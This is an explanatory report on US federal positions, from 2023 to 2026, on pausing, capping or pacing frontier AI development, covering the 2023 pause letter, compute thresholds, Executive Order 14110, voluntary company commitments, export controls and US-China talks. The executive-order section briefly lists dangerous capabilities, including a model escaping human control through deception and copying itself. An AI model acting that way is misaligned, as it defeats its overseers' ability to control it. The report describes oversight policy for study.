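# United States government positions on pausing or capping frontier AI development

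## What a pause or cap is, and who speaks for the United States

In this report, the United States government's positions are the laws, orders, strategies and public statements in which presidents, federal agencies and members of Congress have addressed whether the country should stop or limit frontier AI development. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the training runs that produce them. The question reached the federal government in March 2023, when an open letter asked developers to halt their largest training runs for six months and asked governments to impose a halt if the developers would not. As of December 2026, no federal statute imposed such a halt. By then, federal officials had ordered companies to report large training runs, withdrawn that order, restricted the sale of AI chips abroad and, in 2026, sought to halt particular pieces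 of AI work.

### The letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, mainly called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, immediately and for at least six months. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium."

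Under the letter's proposal, developers and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check compliance. The letter also included requests to policymakers that were not tied to the six months: dedicated AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. A government could meet many of these requests without pausing AI development.

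The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by May 5, 2023, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count had passed 30,000 when the six months ran out, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The laboratories did not stop, and at the end of May the institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" and thought that competition had intensified.

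The letter did not single out a country, propose a legal instrument or specify who would verify the halt. It also gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published a few days later, suggested using the total amount of computation in a training run. It explained that the pause would cover only the largest training runs, which very few companies conduct, and would not affect other research or products already on the market. The institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that the governance work would take longer than that.

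In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks extra time would be well spent now.

### Pause, cap, pacing and the weaker measures

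A pause is a temporary halt to training or developing AI above a stated level, and the 2023 letter is the clearest example. How long a pause delays dangerous capabilities depends on what stops. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, models a six-week delay to a pretraining run (the main, largest stage of training) while the rest of the company's research continues. He estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is very uncertain and applies to AI research in 2026, not 2023, but it is a reason to check whether a proposed pause covers research or only large training runs.

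A cap is a lasting upper limit on the size or capability of AI systems, or on the computing power used to train them. For example, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would monitor training runs of 10^22 FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer) or more, roughly a week's work for 16 Nvidia H100 chips. It would also forbid giving an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Even very low limits need not freeze the technology. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better training data and algorithms would continue to improve AI systems under a fixed ceiling on computing power. A cap also need not be permanent. Finke envisages signatories raising the ceiling in steps as they meet agreed conditions, and a high enough ceiling amounts to ending the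 agreement.

Pacing means slowing the rate of frontier progress without stopping it. The term spread in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for it. Amodei's example is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company develops a markedly more capable model. During that time, the company may not use the model to improve the next ones, but training continues. Someone can favour pacing and oppose a pause, as Amodei does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

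The meaning of "pacing" is still unsettled, however. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level come into being in a given jurisdiction, which could include a long enough pause. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) noted in September that the industry had not agreed whether "paced" development would consist of capability thresholds, the allocation of computing power, or the division of a company's resources between running current models and building new ones. An official's position on "pacing" is therefore less specific than a position on a six-month halt.

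Reporting duties and deployment bans often come up in the same debates but restrict developers less. Under a reporting duty, a developer must tell the government what it is doing and may then go ahead. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed such a duty for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It resembles the tracking that the 2023 letter asked for, rather than the pause. A deployment ban stops a company from releasing a system but not from training it. In the week of the letter, a separate organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, to stop new GPT releases. Had the commission agreed, OpenAI could still have built its next model in private.

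All these measures can be unilateral or reciprocal. In a unilateral pause, one country or company stops regardless of what others do. In a reciprocal pause, one state promises to stop if another also stops, so each needs a way to check that the other has done so. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a state slowing down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any kind of lasting restraint needs international verification. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading and a following country and finds it sustainable as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. A unilateral pause can also come before a reciprocal one. Lifland wants an early pause in AI research partly to show China that the offer of a deal is serious, with development resuming as slowly as possible if China will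 not agree.

A politician who supports "the AI moratorium" may hold either of two nearly opposite views, depending on the year and the bill. In 2023, "moratorium" meant the pause. Fortune (2023) described the letter as a call for a "six-month moratorium on the development of advanced A.I. systems." Since 2025, the word has also been the usual name for a proposed federal ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Because that ban would halt regulation rather than development, someone who wants AI companies to move faster may well support it.

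### Training compute as the yardstick

Most proposals to limit AI need a threshold that an inspector can check before a dangerous system exists. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of operations a computer performs in training a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Multiplying the weekly figure by the number of chips and weeks gives the model's training compute. At that rate, reaching the 10^26 operations in Biden's order would take about 10,000 such chips running at full speed for a year.

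Heim and Koessler give several reasons why regulators like this number. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks. A company can estimate the figure before training starts, and the firm that rents out the chips can check it without learning trade secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers. Training is also easier to cap than later use, because the large clusters it needs are much easier to find. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of just a few can run it afterwards. Most of the world's AI computing power also sits in relatively few data centres.

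Nobody in this literature treats compute as a direct measure of danger. The drafters of the 2025 treaty text write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but capabilities are hard to measure, and a regulator can test them only after training.

A fixed compute cap also permits more capable models over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that they cut it by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years at the low end of that range, or about seven months at the high end. Barnett's plan therefore pairs a cap with restrictions on research, which would be a much more intrusive step for a government to take. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler report that such improvements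 can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and Barnett adds that letting a finished model run for longer on each problem can also raise its capabilities.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, and that it generally should not determine by itself what a developer must ultimately do. A reporting requirement uses the threshold as a first filter, but a cap relies on it much more heavily. A government that has accepted a compute threshold for reporting has therefore conceded little of the case for a cap.

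### Who can commit the country

No single official can state the US position on every aspect of pausing or capping AI development. Congress can bind AI companies directly by passing a statute, which needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Unenacted bills, hearings and letters from committee chairs do not bind companies. The president directs the executive branch and conducts negotiations with other countries, but an order to a private developer needs a basis in the Constitution or an existing statute, and a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Agencies write regulations within the powers that Congress has given them. For instance, the Commerce Department's export controls require a licence to export listed chips. These controls can slow foreign developers without restricting American ones, so they are not a pause in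 the sense of the 2023 letter.

U.S. states can pass laws for developers that do business within their borders, unless federal law displaces them. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties. A state could therefore impose something like a cap on American companies, but it could not make a treaty in which China agreed to a cap in return.

Evidence of a position varies in weight accordingly.

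| Kind of evidence | Force | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Binds companies and the executive branch | A new act of Congress, or a court ruling |
| Executive order | Binds federal agencies; reaches companies only through existing legal powers | The signature of any later president |
| Official strategy | Sets priorities for agencies; creates no duties for companies | A new strategy |
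| Prepared speech | None in law; gives a position the speaker's office has worked out | A later speech or decision |
| Offhand remark | None in law; gives the speaker's view that day | The next remark |
| Silence | None; compatible with almost any view | Any statement at all |

Agency regulations rank just below statutes because they bind companies but depend on a statute for their authority. When two pieces of evidence conflict, the higher-ranked one shows what the policy is, even if the other is newer. For example, a reporting law stays in force even if the president later tells the press that AI should never slow down. The remark may still better predict future policy, because the president can veto a bill or decline to negotiate.

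The first days after the 2023 letter show why the sources at the bottom of the table are weak evidence of government policy. On a Wednesday, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, referred a question from Fox News to the National Security Council. The council had sent no comment more than 24 hours later, and Fox reported that the administration was "silent" on AI. But TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* recorded that Jean-Pierre answered a question about the letter at Thursday's daily briefing by pointing to work already under way. Fox also collected the views of individual members of Congress, including JD Vance, then a first-term senator from Ohio, who thought it was "way too early to say what role Congress should take." Vance became vice president less than two years later, but his answer is evidence only of what he thought that week,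 not of the later administration's policy.

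## The Biden administration's answer to the 2023 pause letter

In its main statements on AI between March and September 2023, the Biden White House neither endorsed nor formally refused a pause. It pointed to guidelines it had already published, then secured voluntary promises from 15 AI companies on testing, security and disclosure. None of the promises limited training. Open opposition to a pause came instead from Pentagon officials and senators, several of whom argued that foreign rivals would not stop.

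### The White House in March and April

The administration's first public answer came on Thursday, March 30, the day after press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre referred Fox News to the National Security Council. In the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Fox correspondent Peter Doocy told her that the signatories wanted the government to regulate AI and asked whether it would. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already addressed a number of the letter's concerns. She added that a "comprehensive process" was under way to give the federal government a consistent approach to AI, and that she had nothing to announce.

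Doocy then quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought the letter asked for too little and predicted that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die." Jean-Pierre joked about Doocy's delivery and again cited the comprehensive process.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published the Blueprint in October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fox News lists its five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to fall back on. None of them concerns how large or capable a model a company may train. Miller (2023) points out in *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'* that the Blueprint also contained no specific enforcement actions. It therefore answered some of the letter's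 requests for regulation, but not its request for a halt. Some outside experts preferred that approach. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told TechTarget that governments needed to upgrade their existing efforts rather than create a fundamentally new regime.

President Biden spoke on April 4, before a meeting with his council of science and technology advisers, which included executives from Microsoft and Google. *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023) reports that the meeting itself was private. In his opening remarks, Biden said AI could help with disease and climate change but might put society, the economy and national security at risk (*Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, Biden, 2023). He said technology companies were responsible for making sure their products are safe "before making them public", and asked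 Congress for a privacy law. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, Biden replied, "It remains to be seen. It could be."

Biden did not mention a pause. Under his rule, safety is also judged at release, so a company can train what it likes before then. Even on releases, the United States was doing less than some allies. Miller notes that Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT the week before over data privacy.

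In the transcripts, neither Doocy nor the reporter who questioned Biden asked whether the administration supported a six-month halt, which helps explain why there is no formal refusal on record. The July and September fact sheets on the White House's agreements with AI companies do not mention a pause. An official may have gone further at another briefing that summer, but on this evidence the White House declined to take up the proposal.

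### The Pentagon's opposition

John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer, was much blunter, saying at a technology conference in Baltimore on May 3 that he "personally" did not advocate a six-month pause, because potential adversaries overseas would keep going. He also suggested a global halt would be virtually impossible to carry out, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023).

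Craig Martell, the department's first chief digital and AI officer, told the same conference that the United States would lose its leadership if it stopped for six months. But DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) quotes him as "scared to death" of generative AI, mainly because people might trust fluent systems that nobody had properly validated.

Three weeks later, Sherman no longer presented this as a personal view. On May 24, he told an intelligence symposium in St. Louis that some people had advocated "taking a knee for six months", and answered, "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community" (Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*).

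Sherman's second remark described what government bodies would do with their own programmes, not a national policy towards private developers, which he had no authority to set. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. John Sherman*, written for his confirmation, he described the chief information officer as the defense secretary's primary adviser on information technology. The job carries no power to permit or stop commercial training runs.

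The letter's pause would have had little effect on most of the Pentagon's existing AI work. Demarest cites a federal watchdog's count of at least 685 AI projects at the department in early 2021, two years before OpenAI released GPT-4, the model the letter used as its threshold. Sherman and Martell had a stronger case on the national lead in general-purpose models, which the military might later want to use. The Future of Life Institute had argued that a six-month pause would not lose that lead. Martell was sure that it would, though he gave no estimate of how far behind China was.

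### The Senate hearing of May 16

Senators briefly discussed the pause at a hearing of the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In the transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), the subject comes up only near the end of the almost three-hour session, when Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked the three witnesses whether they supported a six-month moratorium on "any further AI development."

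Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying it covered only systems like a future GPT-5. But Marcus did not defend the letter's main demand. He said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and would prefer a moratorium on deployment, so that no company could release a system to about 100 million people without outside review.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, thought the letter framed the problem wrongly. He wanted permission to go ahead to depend on audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass before training. A six-month pause left open what would happen when it ended. Altman expected that developers would at some point need to stop because they had found something they did not understand. He also told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. If so,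 the pause would have changed little for the leading laboratory, at least in its largest training runs.

The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, was not sure how practical a pause would be. Hawley asked her whether a pause might help people develop safety standards, but he soon moved on to his preferred remedy, letting people harmed by AI sue the companies.

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, then opposed a pause, saying "The world won't wait." He said adversaries were moving ahead and a "flat stop sign" would worry him very much. He also sat on the Armed Services Committee and had mentioned its many classified briefings on AI, but he gave no details of what rivals were doing. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said, "There will be no pause," reasoning that no body existed to enforce one. Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said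 he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problems.

Blumenthal's argument is strongest against a pause by the United States alone. The letter called for a pause that included all key actors, and Blumenthal assumed other countries would refuse. Booker was right about the law as it stood, but he was a member of Congress, which could change it.

Senators had spent much of the morning on a proposal that could have stopped companies from training some models. Altman wanted a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and to have the power to revoke licences. He thought a threshold based on training compute would be easiest, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, supported such an agency. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, compared AI systems to nuclear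 reactors, which nobody may build without a licence. So there was more support in the room for making companies meet conditions before they proceed than for halting all of them for a fixed period.

Foreign competition also complicated the idea of a licensing agency. Graham warned that no international scheme would work unless it dealt with China. Altman said one danger of regulation was that it could slow American industry while China advanced, but he was more hopeful than Blumenthal about getting other countries to cooperate. He said the United States could use the chip supply chain and its power over the leading companies to set standards that others would have to work with. Congress did not create a licensing agency in 2023.

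### The voluntary commitments

The White House was also dealing with the companies directly. On May 4, the day after Sherman's first remarks, Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the invitation, obtained by Nextgov, Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, proposed a "frank discussion" of the risks in current and near-term AI development. The administration also announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes, and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their systems.

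A broader agreement followed on July 21. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), those four companies and Amazon, Inflection and Meta promised to:

- test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers such as biosecurity and cybersecurity risks;
- share information on managing AI risks with one another, governments, civil society and academia;
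- protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against hackers and insiders;
- make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarks or other ways to show users that content is AI-generated;
- report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
- prioritise research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
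- develop and deploy advanced AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the eight promises caps compute or capability, delays a training run or gives the government a say in whether one starts, and the last is to build more advanced AI. The promise to test comes closest to a limit, but a company can finish training before it tests, and the fact sheet does not specify any result that would require the company to withhold a model.

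The July commitments applied to much the same models as the pause letter. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, quotes the commitments as covering models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4. But the White House assumed that companies would keep training such models, and asked only for precautions.

On September 12, eight more companies made the same promises: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For this second round, the White House changed the scope to cover models more powerful than each company's own best model, which brought in companies behind the frontier. Apple joined in July 2024.

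In September the White House called the promises a "bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order, which Biden signed the next month as Executive Order 14110. Prabhakar had acknowledged the promises' weakness in an August interview, published in Fortune as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming 'fast'*. She said that the market limits how far a company can go by itself, however good its intentions, and that government had to do its part.

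Prabhakar also compared AI to medicine, saying that she could not predict exactly how her daily pill would interact with her cells, but that clinical trials had made such drugs safe enough to use. Her comparison matches Biden's rule that a product should be tested before it is released. That rule does not address a model that becomes dangerous during training, a possibility Altman had raised in the Senate.

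The White House also did not use the commitments to seek restraint from China, the country Sherman and Graham were worried about. It listed 20 governments that it had consulted on the commitments, including those of India, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not China's.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues tested this by turning the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

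The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This matters for national security because a rival that steals the weights gets the model without training it.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure, so a company with a low score may still have kept its word. A firm may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, and some signatories largely do not develop models. Companies with high scores may already have been doing what they pledged, so those scores do not show that the White House changed anything. The researchers blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments, which were often vaguely worded and came with no White House system for monitoring compliance or informing the public about it.

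## Reporting thresholds instead of caps, October 2023 to January 2025

Executive Order 14110, which the White House had promised in September 2023 and President Biden signed on October 30, turned part of the companies' voluntary disclosure into a legal duty. It required companies to tell the federal government about AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about the largest computing clusters, but it did not limit the size of the models they could train. Over the following 15 months, the administration moved to limit computing power in other countries, while it wanted American companies to stay ahead.

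### What companies had to report

In the opening section of his executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden wrote that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment", whereas the signatories of the pause letter had seen that speed as a reason to pause.

Section 4.2 applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts to make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model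 met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using these abilities.

A company cannot be sure before training a model whether it will fit that description. The order also set numerical thresholds, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own.

| What the threshold applied to | Level that triggered a report |
|---|---|
| AI models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
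| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in a single data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a model of DNA or proteins can be far smaller than a chatbot and still help someone design a pathogen.

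Developers had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights against theft and sabotage. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws by acting as attackers, and any measures taken in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, the order did not require companies to run tests, but they had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

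Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. Enforcing a cap would require the same information. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models.

### From threshold to report

The legal basis for the reports was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the president ensure that American industry can supply the military. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained the connection when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). The act lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what the country's industry can do for national defense. The bureau argued that makers of military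 equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software would need to build foundation models into their products, so the government had to know who was making these models and whether the models were reliable and secure.

Some of this reasoning pointed towards more AI development. The bureau said one purpose of the reports was to find out whether the government needed to "stimulate development" of dual-use foundation models, and another was to learn about dangerous capabilities that an enemy might exploit. For both purposes, the bureau relied on its power to ask questions.

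The bureau first used that power on January 26, 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing these models or planning to. The permanent rule, proposed on September 11, would have made reporting quarterly. Each company would send an email by the middle of January, April, July and October, listing any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct in the next six months. The bureau would reply with detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, another 14 to complete an incomplete answer, and seven to respond to follow-up questions.

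For example, a company planning to start a large run in August would have notified the bureau by April 15 and answered its questions by about the end of May. It could then have started the run as planned, because the rule contained no approval step or waiting period. The bureau could not have blocked the run, whatever the answers were. The reporting burden was also small. The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies had to file.

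The order came closest to restricting training by directing the Department of Homeland Security to report within 180 days on AI models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, with recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of those models. So Biden had at least considered that the government might someday regulate training, but no limit on training followed while he was in office.

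The reporting rule never got past the proposal stage under Biden. A November 2024 copy of *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as not finalised. President Trump revoked the underlying order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

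### How large 10^26 operations is

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. Together the chips would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the 10^26 threshold in about 29 days. They would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 in about 42 minutes.

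The order required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its peak, would complete 10^26 operations in under 12 days. The government would thus have known about the few sites where a company could do such a run quickly. A smaller cluster could still reach 10^26 operations by running for longer, but then the developer would have had to report the model.

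In 2023 the reporting threshold was higher than the training compute of the models under debate. GPT-4, the reference point in the pause letter, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or about a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute. As late as September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the Federal Register that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters. The order was mainly a way for the government to get advance notice of the next generation of models.

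That generation arrived in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish such figures, so any number for 2026 has to be extrapolated. Epoch AI had found that the training compute of the largest models grew by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, the largest runs of mid-2026 would use at least 2 × 10^27 operations, or 20 times the threshold. If Biden had made 10^26 a cap in 2023, companies could still have trained models with about five times the compute of GPT-4, but the cap would have started to limit them by 2025.

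### Keeping the American lead

A year after the order, Biden set out his goals for frontier AI in much more detail in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The memorandum, dated October 24, directed agencies to "promote progress, innovation, and competition" in American AI development. It warned that competitors were working hard to catch up and that losing the country's technological edge would greatly harm national security. It also said AI progress showed little sign of slowing, and treated this as a reason for the government to adopt the technology faster.

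Several of the memorandum's instructions would have sped up frontier training. The White House chief of staff's office was to streamline permits for data centres and their power supplies, and other agencies were to bring in foreign AI experts more quickly. According to the memorandum, the country had to keep building the world's most advanced AI chips and computing facilities to maintain its lead. In the White House's *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024), Brainard, Biden's national economic adviser, also called American leadership in the most advanced models vital to national security.

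The memorandum also gave the AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department, 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and whether a model could behave maliciously on its own or automate the development of other models that could do these things. Companies' participation was voluntary. If the institute found that a model could seriously harm the public, it was to tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but the memorandum gave it no power to delay the model's release or the training of a successor.

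On January 13, 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI diffusion rule, which set much stricter limits, though not on American training. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. For many countries, the bureau would presume approval only up to a fixed quantity of computing power. Those countries could train any model with the chips they received, but the import ceiling was closer to a compute cap than anything Biden imposed on American companies.

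The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that a developer would need a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more, and that the bureau would presume approval for exports to a group of close allies. The control applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. The bureau reused the threshold from Biden's order but attached a stronger consequence, because it could refuse a licence. A company that trained a model in the United States and kept the weights there did not need a licence.

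The rule could influence where American developers built data centres, because a company that wanted to train models abroad might need permission to ship its chips there. It did not limit how many chips a company could use at home. Exporters had 120 days before they had to comply with most of the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*. The Trump administration told officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes.

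### Talking to China about AI risk

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The first official meeting took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Beforehand, an American official told reporters that the talks would not focus on "any particular deliverables" and that the United States was not seeking a joint statement, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). Tarun Chhabra, a senior director at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, an acting special envoy from the State Department, led the American delegation, and neither was senior enough to commit the country to much.

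The official also ruled out bargaining over American restrictions on China, saying, "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*). These policies included the export controls on advanced chips, and easing those controls was probably the concession China wanted most. By excluding them, the administration gave up its best leverage for any deal in which both countries limited AI development. It had reason to do so, since it saw China's military and security use of AI as a threat to the United States and its allies.

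Both governments described the meeting as constructive but criticized each other. In the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Watson said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that China's foreign ministry said it had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure. China-US Focus (2024) recorded no decisions or joint statement. Neither government publicly reported discussing a pause or cap.

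The two presidents did agree on one limit six months later, when they met in Lima on November 16. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. When a reporter pointed out that China had declined weeks earlier to support similar language at a conference in Seoul, Sullivan would not explain what had changed.

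In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan also said he did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He saw the longer-term risk as two nuclear powers with advanced AI failing to agree on "basically anything" in this area, and he thought a simple principle was a good place to start. Asked whether the incoming Trump administration would honour it, he said he had received no assurances.

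The Lima statement is an encouraging but weak precedent for a reciprocal pause. It shows that Washington and Beijing could agree on something AI should not do. But the United States had already adopted the principle and had been pressing China and Russia to match it, so Biden gave up nothing. The statement also included no way for either side to check the other's compliance. A pause would require both countries to stop work they valued, and each would want proof that the other had stopped.

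### Congress: licences, funding and a "Manhattan Project"

The strongest proposal in Congress for controlling frontier development came in September 2023, several weeks before Biden's order. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the Senate hearing in May, published a legislative framework under which an independent body would license AI developers. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* quotes Blumenthal as calling it the first tough blueprint for "real, enforceable AI protections." The framework would also have made companies liable for harm and limited exports of AI technology to adversaries, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*.

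DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) reports that companies would have needed a licence to develop advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. This was stricter than Biden's order because it covered GPT-4, which was well below the order's reporting threshold, and because a licensing body can refuse permission. The framework might therefore have stopped an individual company from training a model, but it set no cap on all companies. Blumenthal had rejected a general pause but supported licensing. He hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023, but Congress did not enact the framework.

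A second bipartisan group, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, proposed a narrower licence in April 2024 to address extreme risks from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. Developers of certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to notify the government before training, but would have needed a licence only for release. Congress did not adopt this plan either.

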